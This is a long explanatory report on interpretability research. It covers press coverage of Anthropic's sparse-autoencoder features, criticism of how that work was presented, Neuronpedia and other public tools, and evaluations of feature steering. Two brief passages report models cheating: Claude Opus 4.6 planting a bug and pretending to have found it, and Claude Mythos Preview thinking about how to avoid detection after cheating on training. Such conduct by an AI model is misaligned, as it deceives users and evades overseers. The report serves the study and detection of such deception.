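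Neither version is a full record of what Olah told the Times. A reader of the original article quoted another of his remarks, that many challenges remained but "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Deccan Herald's version omits it, so that newspaper cut some optimism as well.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, reviewed a summary of the research for Roose at the Times and called it a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability *might* be possible. He added that understanding models would help people build better tools for controlling them. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box*, which summarised the Times article, cited him for the hope that companies "will soon have much more control over their creations". Its quotation from Andreas contains neither "soon" nor "much more", and the GZERO article includes no caution about the results.

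### Which cautions reached readers

Some headlines exaggerated the results, but the articles under them usually explained that much remained to be done. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) begins by narrowing the claim to "portions" of the model's "mind", and later quotes the researchers' admission that they didn't know how many features there were or whether finding all of them was the right goal. AIwire's *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024) specifies that the features came from the middle layer. VentureBeat had a playful headline about tricking Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge, but its article described the research as very early and limited in scope.

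But nearly all the cautions in these articles concerned completeness. The researchers had found millions of features, but there might be billions, and finding the rest would be expensive. Such limits suggest that the method is sound and needs more money and time. The paper also contains doubts about validity, which are harder to resolve with money. The researchers had no list of true features to compare theirs with, they couldn't reliably measure how often a feature missed its concept, and they hadn't rigorously compared their steering with simpler methods. None of these doubts appears in Perrigo's article, the Axios article or either reprint of Roose's.

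The journalists were following Anthropic here. The company's blog post ends with three problems: the set of features was incomplete, nobody knew how the model used the features, and nobody had shown that they could improve safety. The post doesn't mention the lack of a ground truth or the reconstruction error, so a journalist working from it and an interview would have had little reason to ask whether the features were the right ones.

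The most important overstatement began in Anthropic's statements, and it came more from which cautions the company chose to include than from any single false sentence. Headlines exaggerated it, and the articles added some errors, the worst being TIME's account of the unsafe code. The paper is much more careful than the company's statements or the press coverage, though a few of its summary sentences are also too broad, as one critic pointed out the day it was published.

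### Stephen Casper's predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper on 5 May 2024, with a probability for each. When the paper came out sixteen days later, he judged that it had fulfilled only the first three, which were the only ones he had thought more likely than not.

He also scored the paper against his expectations. For a prediction with probability *p*, the paper earned 1 − *p* points if the prediction came true and lost *p* points if it didn't. The total was −0.74. This score equals the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of all the probabilities, so Casper had expected about 3.74 successes and saw 3. Chance could easily explain such a small shortfall, and his argument depends much more on which predictions failed.

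The third prediction was that the paper would offer a proof of concept for some useful type of task, and Casper accepted the safety-related features as one. The sixth was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour *competitively*, meaning at least as well as existing methods could. He saw two problems with counting the steering experiments towards this prediction. The researchers had chosen edits that their features happened to make easy, but a proper test would choose the edits before seeing whether SAEs could perform them. They also hadn't compared their edits with fine-tuning, other steering methods or other established ways to change a model.

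The second complaint is slightly too strong, because the paper does include a comparison with simple steering vectors. But that comparison was too small and too favourable to the dictionary to resolve the complaint.

Casper called the paper "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights". His harsher criticism was about presentation, including general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This statement is certainly true if it means *some* features, which is all the first part of the paper sets out to show, but readers could take it to mean features in general. The 2026 version still lists it as a key result. Casper also complained that the paper didn't discuss earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT. He argued that peer review would normally catch such omissions, but Anthropic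 didn't submit this work for peer review.

He was beginning to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did. He used the term for research that earns credit for safety in the news, on social media and with governments without making systems safer. He thought Anthropic had arranged for the Times article to appear alongside the paper, though he acknowledged that the article contained useful criticism.

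As an example of the harm, Casper pointed to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz dismissed worries about black-box models, writing that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Casper cited the memo on the day the Claude 3 Sonnet paper was published, so the memo was almost certainly a reaction to earlier work, not to that paper.

### Replies to Casper

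Several readers thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for the memo. One pointed out that the interpretability team had said clearly that the problem was far from solved, and another blamed plain dishonesty by the venture capital firm. Casper largely agreed, but he thought that when people in government come to believe that someone has solved interpretability, it is worth asking where they got the idea, and that broad claims in research papers contribute. Another reader suggested that researchers should write in ways that are hard to misuse, but admitted that this might be too much of a burden.

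This seems right but incomplete. Anthropic can't prevent a lobbyist from misrepresenting its work, but adding "some" to a summary sentence is easy, and the company had a communications team to consider such wording.

Other replies defended the paper's value. One reader thought it was important to learn whether the method works on large models at all, because larger models might have been harder to take apart, or easier if they relied less on superposition. Independent researchers could run many of the tests Casper wanted, but they couldn't train SAEs on a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. This reader was willing to wait for robustness tests, and would agree with Casper more if Anthropic made no significant progress on them within a year. Another noted that Casper had said the paper fell short of expectations, not that it was worthless, much as a profitable company's share price can fall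 after disappointing results.

Readers also disagreed about whether excitement itself was good. One argued that eye-catching results help attract people to the field, and another that hype is useful because it provokes sharp criticism and exposes weaknesses. A researcher who shared some of Casper's concerns objected that the online buzz greatly exaggerated the paper's importance, as it had with the team's earlier work. The researcher thought it was especially bad to overrate a field whose purpose includes detecting subtle and dangerous failures.

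That last point is the strongest reply to the case for excitement. Interpretability is supposed to help people detect when a model that looks safe isn't. People who trust it too much could release a dangerous model because they found no problems with it. The same researcher doubted that a complete catalogue of features could support judgements about safety without much better technology, and wanted to see simpler methods that were useful right away.

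Golden Gate Claude and the feature browser gave many people a concrete idea of what interpretability research is, and may have drawn some of the people who later tested the claims into the field. No one in the discussion measured these benefits or the downsides of the excitement.

### The black box opens again, 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic published research on circuit tracing, which follows how features influence one another from layer to layer. The announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), again had a title about the mind, but Anthropic admitted near the beginning that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

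In the Fortune article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, Kahn (2025) reported the researchers' claim of a fundamental breakthrough in understanding "exactly" how language models work. He compared the method to fMRI, a scan that shows which parts of a brain are active during a task. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told him that in another year or two they would know more about how models think than about how people think, but didn't explain how anyone could measure this.

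Kahn described the method's limits in detail. It trains a second model, made of interpretable features, to approximate the first, so researchers can't see anything the approximation misses. It also doesn't capture what determines where the attention layers focus, and an expert needed several hours to trace the circuits behind a prompt of only a few dozen words. The first limit concerns validity, a kind of doubt missing from most coverage a year earlier.

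TIME's second article on Anthropic's research, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, was less consistent. Perrigo wrote that researchers could see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active at any step. This is true of the neurons, since a computer can record their activations exactly. But the features and circuits come from an approximation of the model, and later in the article Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

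Perrigo also described an experiment in which Claude completed a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active before Claude began the line. When they suppressed it, the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed a feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar". Because they were weakening features that the model had activated by itself, the results gave some evidence of what those features normally do, which Golden Gate Claude's replies could not.

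Headlines about the black box became repetitive. In May 2024, Wired announced that Anthropic had figured out a way to look inside. Pastor later wrote *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box* for the technology site Xataka On, with a headline that ended "Until Now".

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure includes the dead entries in the largest dictionary, which had only about 11.7 million live features. The error matters because Amodei measured progress by comparing the 30 million with an estimate of a billion or more concepts in even a small model. By that comparison, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts, but counting only live features puts the share closer to 1 percent.

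In 2024, Amodei had said only that Anthropic was starting to make progress toward an MRI. In the essay, he wrote that recent results made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei called Golden Gate Claude the most memorable use of a method that he said was almost like zapping a precise part of someone's brain.

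Amodei also acknowledged that there was still a gap between abstract theory and practical value, and that even a complete list of concepts and circuits wouldn't by itself reduce any risk. His main evidence that the gap was closing was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is the kind of practical test Casper had asked for, although the teams that used the tools might have succeeded without them.

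### Minds, maps and workspaces, 2026

By 2026, writers were describing the 2024 work in terms that came later. Infotechzy (2026) reposted an MIT Technology Review piece that named interpretability one of the year's breakthrough technologies. According to the piece, Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had built "a kind of microscope" for looking inside Claude. Anthropic's May 2024 blog post had used the image of a map, and the company used the microscope comparison a year later for its circuit-tracing tool.

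In February 2026, The New Yorker published *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*, a long article by Lewis-Kraus that started from what was unknown rather than what had been discovered. He called language models black boxes and interpretability researchers "new cartographers" who had begun to map the terrain. He also adopted the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that it is acceptable not to know whether such systems are intelligent or conscious. The New York Times, which had described AI as a little less mysterious in 2024, now ran an article headlined *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem*.

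In July 2026, Anthropic announced that new findings had "changed our understanding of how Claude's mind works". Its researchers had developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates from the model's activations which words the model is likely to use soon, though not necessarily next, and doesn't use a learned dictionary. The researchers called what it revealed the J-space and compared it to the global workspace, part of a theory of how people become conscious of some of the information in their brains. Anthropic worked with Neuronpedia on a public demonstration.

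The headlines again made the model sound like a person. Axios ran *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), but the article made clear that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. MIT Technology Review ran Heaven's *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (2026), but the text, which Fast Feed reposted, twice reminds readers that Claude is not a person.

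In Heaven's most striking example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a large body of code, then decided to plant one and pretend it had found it. As it changed course, the words "panic" and "fake" appeared in the J-space. Heaven called this unnerving but still a very sophisticated form of word association. The model also wrote out its plan to cheat in its visible reasoning, so the example doesn't show that the tool can detect a plan the model doesn't write out.

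Heaven compared the J-lens to a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, told him that the work was very good, but that something could be present in the model without showing up in the lens. For auditing, McGrath said, "you probably want more of a guarantee". Templeton and colleagues had found this question of sensitivity hard to answer for their features, and the May 2024 articles had left it out.

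Some readers had grown tired of the announcements. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary published on the AI platform Hugging Face, was subtitled "Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?" and opened by saying that Anthropic had managed to monitor Claude's thoughts, adding "Again?"

By 2026, however, Anthropic had changed how it involved outsiders. In 2024, the independent scientist in the Times article had seen a summary of the research. In 2026, the company published *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They had discussed the findings with Jack Lindsey over several rounds before publication, and Anthropic revised its report during that time, partly in response to their questions.

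## Neuronpedia and other public tools, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's browser let people read about Claude's features, but once Golden Gate Claude went offline, they could no longer change one and see what happened. Neuronpedia lets them do both with smaller models whose weights are public. The site launched almost a year before Golden Gate Claude as a game about neurons.

### From a game to a research tool

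Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He started with OpenAI's code and data for explaining neurons automatically, and data from Nanda's Neuroscope. GPT-4's explanations often weren't good, so Lin asked the public for better ones. In his pixel-art role-playing game, players read the texts that activated a neuron, wrote an explanation and received a score. They could also check other people's explanations to earn "Bones", which they could exchange for hats for their characters and pets.

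Players wrote more than 3,000 explanations during the beta test, and over half scored higher than GPT-4's. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) reported an eventual total of over 10,000, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The scores came from OpenAI's method, which Lin knew often ignored context. If a neuron's top texts contained "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" often outscored the better one, "cat with a color before it". The players' higher scores therefore may not mean that they understood the neurons better than GPT-4 did.

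The game also helped with only one part of one research question. In early 2024, Lin closed it and worked with Joseph Bloom, whose GPT-2 dictionaries the site had begun to host, to rebuild the site for researchers. Even a small model can have hundreds of thousands of dictionary entries, and someone has to find example texts for each one, label it and store the results. Lin and Bloom wanted to do this work once and share the results with everybody, as biologists do with databases of genes and proteins.

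Neuronpedia had more than 600,000 dashboards when it announced the change in March 2024. It also had a programming interface (API) that let other software request a feature's data directly, though Lin asked people not to do so "100,000 times in a loop". In the announcement, Lin and Bloom also addressed the question "what if SAEs suck?" They wrote that they were cautiously optimistic, and that they hoped the site would help people find out quickly if the method was bad.

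Neuronpedia was short of money at first. Lin's donation request on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, lists $2,500 from Manifund among his earlier grants. By 9 February 2024 he had spent all his funding and was paying the bills himself. He asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund then financed a year of work. Later supporters include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, several of whose methods the site hosts.

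In March 2025, Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data, so anyone could run a private copy. The data covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and similar entries and over 50 million explanations. In 2026, Neuronpedia's home page offers a search of 50 million entries. The site already had more than that in 2025, so the figure may be old or cover only the searchable entries. None of these figures is a count of distinct concepts, because dictionaries for neighbouring layers, or of different sizes, contain many near-duplicates.

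### Searching, testing and sharing

Visitors can search for features by label or by text. A label search lists the features whose labels are closest in meaning to the query, so it can miss a feature with a bad label. A text search runs a passage through the model and lists the features most active on it.

An example in Neuronpedia's documentation uses a sentence about the Dickens novel *Great Expectations*. If the visitor selects only the tokens of the title, the site adds up each feature's activations on those tokens and re-sorts the features by the total. The top result is then a feature that responds to "Great", not one about the novel. The visitor can also limit the results to certain layers. As in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, the most active features aren't necessarily the ones that affect the answer.

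On a feature's page, visitors can type a new sentence and see how strongly the feature activates on each token. Lin and Bloom considered this function crucial because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading. Visitors can also use it to look for texts that should activate the feature but don't.

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, visitors can vote on a feature's label, write their own, leave comments and collect features in lists. Every feature has its own link, and Neuronpedia stores searches and steered replies so that a shared link opens the same result. A reader who doubts a claim about a feature can therefore open that feature and test it on a different sentence.

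### One steering session

Neuronpedia's *Steering* compares the site's steering page to Golden Gate Claude, except that visitors can use any feature. Here is how one could try to make an Eiffel Tower version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 32 layers:

1. The visitor selects the model and searches for "Eiffel Tower". Matching features turn up in dictionaries from layer 3 to layer 27. In layer 15, near the middle, only feature 21576 clearly fits. Its top texts are about the tower, and its highest recorded strength is 4.77.
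2. The visitor adds the feature and moves its strength slider to 8, about 1.7 times that maximum.
3. The visitor types "Who are you?", and the site sends the question to both the default model and the steered one.
4. The default reply appears on the left and the steered one on the right, where the model pretends to be a large metal structure.
5. The visitor clicks "Share" to save the conversation and get a link to it.

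By default, Neuronpedia adds the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature. If *s* is the chosen strength and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction, the edit is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}$$

Unlike clamping, this adds the full amount even where the feature is already on.

It is hard to find a strength that suits more than one question, as these results for the same feature show.

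| Question | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model pretends to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, except perhaps a hint of French food and culture | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

Anthropic's setting of 10 times the maximum would be about 48 here, but strengths above 20 nearly always produced gibberish. Activation vectors in this layer have a typical length of about 15, so adding 48 along one direction would outweigh everything else in the vector. The bridge feature's maximum may have been smaller relative to Claude's vectors, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't published how long those vectors are.

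Two replies can also differ by chance. At temperature zero, a model always chooses its most likely next token, so any difference comes from steering. Repeating the question with an unrelated feature at the same strength would also help. If the model still talked strangely, but not about Paris, the visitor could separate the effect of this particular direction from the effect of strong steering in general.

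### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Goodfire

OpenAI published its own feature viewer on 6 June 2024, sixteen days after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. Their sparse autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries for each token, so it doesn't need a penalty to keep the rest at zero. They reported few dead entries even in their largest dictionaries.

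The viewer showed texts on which a feature was active and had a button that opened a random feature. The texts came from a public collection instead of OpenAI's training data. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, Willison (2024) described finding a feature that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. He also quoted a notice that only 65,536 features were available, which is about 0.4 percent of the dictionary.

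OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported that many of the dictionary's features had no clear pattern and that there was no good way to check an interpretation. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. Unlike the share of variance Anthropic reported, this figure reflects how much the missing part affects the model's performance. OpenAI released the dictionary weights for GPT-2 Small but not for GPT-4.

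In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Gemma Scope* that training costs limited research outside companies, and that dictionaries for proprietary models were hard for others to build on. They trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, covering every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. The training used over 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. They released all the weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution.

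Gemma Scope also reduces the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Its SAEs penalize the number of active entries instead of their total strength, and they use a JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. In the invented example from the first section, the bias reduced strengths of 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 and no bias would keep them at 3 and 1, and the reconstruction would be exact.

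Neuronpedia's demonstration for newcomers, *Gemma Scope* (2024), begins with the explanation that language models are "grown, not designed". In December, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the collection to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions trained for chat. By then, the team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, but hoped the dictionaries would still be useful to others.

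In September 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire opened a chat interface for Llama 3 8B. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* says the aim was to show people "what interpretability techniques can and cannot do", since most of the research had appeared only as papers or feature browsers. The interface used attribution to suggest features that had affected a reply, and users could then raise or lower them. It limited changes to the range between a feature's observed maximum and the negative of that value, which was much narrower than the range Anthropic had explored.

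Goodfire trained its dictionary on real conversations with chatbots. Dictionaries trained on web text had worked less well for chat, perhaps because they lacked features that activate on the special tokens marking each turn. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained without chats, so they may have had the same weakness.

Goodfire also reported that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Raising one feature was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but preventing one often required lowering several, because the dictionary contained "echo" features that responded to similar texts. This somewhat supports the worry that Golden Gate Claude showed only the easier kind of steering, but Goodfire hadn't published how often each case occurred.

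### What outsiders could check

The table compares access to each dictionary when its public tool appeared.

| Dictionary | Weights | Example texts | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | Closed | In a public browser | One feature at one fixed setting, for 24 hours |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Closed | For 65,536 of 16 million features | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope | Open | On Neuronpedia | Any feature, with the user's own code |
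| Goodfire, Llama 3 8B | Closed | With harmful material removed | Many features, within set limits |

Outsiders can use example texts to judge whether a label looks plausible, and interventions to test whether a direction has the expected effect. With the dictionary's weights, they can also replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, leaving out the reconstruction error that Golden Gate Claude kept. Lieberum and colleagues did this with Gemma and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on the same dictionaries.

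Outsiders can also compare whole dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 entries, and shows examples as Neuronpedia dashboards. Two features, one from each dictionary, have a cosine similarity of 0.99, respond to the same texts and promote similar words. But the larger dictionary's feature for "make sure" has a similarity of only about 0.3 to its closest match in the smaller one. Readers had no way to match features between Anthropic's 1M and 34M dictionaries.

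Even open tools can leave out the features that matter most for safety. Goodfire filtered many harmful features out of its chat interface and invited safety researchers to ask for them. It later trained dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and removed about 30 percent and 3.5 percent of their features, respectively, though not all of those were harmful. Someone who searched for a feature about weapons and found none couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to find it or Goodfire had removed it.

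Goodfire closed the chat interface and its API by February 2026, but the features of a later dictionary are still available. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released two dictionaries in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and Neuronpedia added the larger one in November 2025. Anthropic never released its Claude dictionaries, so nobody outside the company can repeat the Golden Gate Bridge experiment on the original model or find out what the feature does at normal strength. Tests on Gemma or Llama can show whether the method tends to work, but a feature there may behave differently from its counterpart in Claude.

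### Beyond dictionary features

Neuronpedia's first collaboration with Anthropic, in June 2025, was a public version of circuit tracing. A visitor enters a prompt, and the program draws an **attribution graph**, a diagram of how features contributed to the model's next token. The program traces influence from one feature to the next using transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. For the earlier question about Kobe Bryant, a graph might show a path from Bryant through Los Angeles and California to Sacramento. The visitor can steer a feature in the graph to check whether the path affects the model's output.

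Since November 2025, the graphs have come with two scores. The replacement score estimates how much of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through features instead of unexplained error, and the completeness score estimates how much of the input to each part of the graph comes from explained sources. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes a project by Giuseppe Birardi that automatically simplified graphs about US state capitals. The simplified graphs scored about 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, so they left out almost half of the influence.

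The **Assistant Axis**, added in January 2026, is a single direction that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual role as an assistant. Visitors can compare an ordinary Llama 70B with one whose activations the program caps along this direction. With a cap of 5, for example, a value of 8 becomes 5 and a value of 3 stays the same, whereas clamping would change both. In principle, a cap can prevent extreme drift without affecting most normal conversations. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) invited visitors to try to break it and acknowledged that this was possible.

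A **natural language autoencoder**, which Neuronpedia added in May 2026, describes an activation in sentences instead of as a list of features. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text. If the recovered activation is close to the original, the text probably preserved much of the original's information, but it could still be false or misleading. Lin and Chanin (2026) warned in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that these systems can invent explanations.

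Lin and Chanin also gave the verbalizer the directions of individual SAE features. It sometimes produced reasonable labels, but they had "no idea" why. They called the experiment very unscientific and asked for proper tests.

The natural language autoencoders are split between open and closed models, as the 2024 tools were. Anthropic reported that the method revealed Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after cheating on a training task. The public version runs on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so outsiders can test how often the method produces made-up claims on those models, but can't check the Claude example.

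Neuronpedia has since added the Jacobian lens and a browser for attention heads. Its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, with explanations from researchers. The site moved from neurons to SAE features in 2024 and now offers both.

### Evidence of use

The evidence that researchers and students use these tools is better than the evidence that the general public does. Neuronpedia's home page gives no visitor figures. In April 2026, ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded 794 stars and 98 forks for Neuronpedia's code on GitHub. Stars are similar to bookmarks, and forks are copies that people can modify, so both measure developers' interest in the code and are weak evidence of how many people browse the features.

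Besides the work on GPT-2 dictionaries and Birardi's circuits, other signs suggest that researchers rely on Neuronpedia for experiments. The site added Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", in time for researchers to use it in their replies to reviewers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The site's API accepts up to 240 steering requests an hour, which is enough for small experiments without renting a computer that can run the model.

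Teachers use the tools too. A course at Northeastern University introduces SAE features through Neuronpedia, then teaches students to make steering vectors from contrasting examples. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, planned to replace the original Gemma Scope dictionaries in its exercises with those from Gemma Scope 2. Hussein and colleagues ended their illustrated introduction, written for a wider audience, with Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope demonstration, where readers can change a feature's strength and see how the model's replies change.

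## Tests of feature steering against simpler methods, October 2024 to 2026

Golden Gate Claude and Neuronpedia's steering page show that turning up a feature can change what a model writes. But a user could often get the same change by adding a sentence to the prompt. Researchers have to measure steering's side effects and compare it with simpler methods to judge it as a way of controlling a model.

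### Seven cases chosen because features worked

In a small first comparison in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues built "few-shot" steering vectors from one or two examples. These vectors matched the dictionary features in two of seven cases and failed in the other five.

Both methods mostly started from the same examples, which was fair. But the researchers judged the replies by eye instead of scoring them, and called the comparison qualitative.

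The bigger problem is that the comparison included only cases where the feature had already worked, which can make the better method look worse. Suppose that out of 100 concepts, features work for 35 and few-shot vectors for 50, with 10 concepts in both groups. Vectors are better overall, but a test on only the 35 concepts where features work would show vectors succeeding on 10, or two in seven, the same proportion as in the paper. A test on only the 50 concepts where vectors work would show features succeeding on one in five.

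The seven cases therefore show that a feature can succeed where a crude vector fails, but not which method succeeds more often. Templeton and colleagues left a rigorous comparison to future work.

### Anthropic's October 2024 evaluation

Anthropic published larger tests five months later, in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers took 29 features from the 34M dictionary, most related to social bias or politics, and steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They used the procedure from the earlier paper, so a strength of 5 presumably means five times the feature's observed maximum.

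To check whether steering damaged the model's general abilities, the researchers used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They measured the intended effects with BBQ, a test for nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice opinion questions about abortion and immigration. They sampled only ten answers to each question, so small differences could be noise.

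Accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that this range, which they called the "sweet spot", was the same for all 29 features. The earlier paper used a strength of 10, which is outside the range, to make Claude identify itself as the bridge.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that this test measures only damage. A feature with no effect on the model would pass it at any strength. The bias and opinion tests partly address this objection. Several features had large effects inside the range, but others had very little effect.

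In one example from the appendix, the researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different strengths of steering with a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness". Without steering, Claude gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it wrote that "she answered politely", then explained that nursing had historically been female-dominated but that there were many male nurses. At strength 12, it did not complete the sentence and instead wrote about getting more men into elementary teaching.

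### Effects on other topics

A feature for multiple perspectives and balance gave the most encouraging results. Raising it from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent. The overall BBQ bias score fell by about 3 percent, and accuracy stayed about the same. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also reduced bias in all nine categories, with a slight loss of accuracy.

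The gender feature was less predictable. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. Someone who trusted the label might have turned this feature up to make the model fairer. Anthropic noted that its labels describe the topics on which features are active, which doesn't show whether a feature will increase or decrease bias.

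Steering had similar side effects on the opinion questions. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although the feature didn't seem to fire on texts about immigration. Steering with the feature chosen for immigration increased that share by only 3.9 points. The appendix describes that feature as responding to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, so it may have been too narrow for the questions.

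Prompts also have side effects, so these count less heavily against steering. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tried five prompts on each topic, from strong support to strong opposition. The table shows how far the answers moved.

| Method | Change in anti-abortion answers | Change in anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | 50 points | 21.6 points |
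| Abortion prompts, lowest to highest result | 70.2 points (12.8% to 83.0%) | 35.2 points (16.3% to 51.5%) |
| Immigration prompts, lowest to highest result | 22.3 points (29.6% to 51.9%) | 50.9 points (4.3% to 55.2%) |

For all three, the effect on the other topic was 43 to 50 percent as large as the effect on the intended one. By this measure, prompts were no more specific than the anti-abortion feature, but they changed answers more on their intended topics. Their effects weren't perfectly predictable either. A prompt expressing general opposition to abortion produced anti-abortion answers 83 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for one expressing strong opposition.

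Anthropic considered these experiments too limited to show that either method was better. They also don't show whether the prompts reduced the model's accuracy. Some of the side effects may reflect which opinions tend to appear together in the model's training text. If people who oppose abortion also tend to write against immigration, pushing a model toward one view may also push it toward the other, whichever method is used.

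Anthropic concluded from its own researchers' evidence that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes" in a model's output, and that anyone deploying a steered model would need to evaluate it carefully first. This conclusion was much more cautious than the May 2024 announcement of Golden Gate Claude.

### AxBench

Anthropic had tested a few features on a closed model. In January 2025, a group mostly from Stanford University published *AxBench*, which compares a dozen ways of steering two open models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2. The researchers tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it.

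For each concept, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice, and steered it toward the concept while it answered. They tried 14 strengths, used half the instructions to choose the best one and scored the replies to the other half. A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

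$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent, helpful reply that never mentions the concept scores zero, as does gibberish full of words related to the concept. A reply with scores of 1, 1 and 2 gets 1.2 overall.

The table shows the average scores for the main methods and how often each beat the SAE feature on the same concept, counting a tie as half a win.

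| Method | How it works | Score (0 to 2) | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by a language model | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of additional weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and steer | 0.543 | 81.8% |
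| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | Adds the feature's direction | 0.165 | — |
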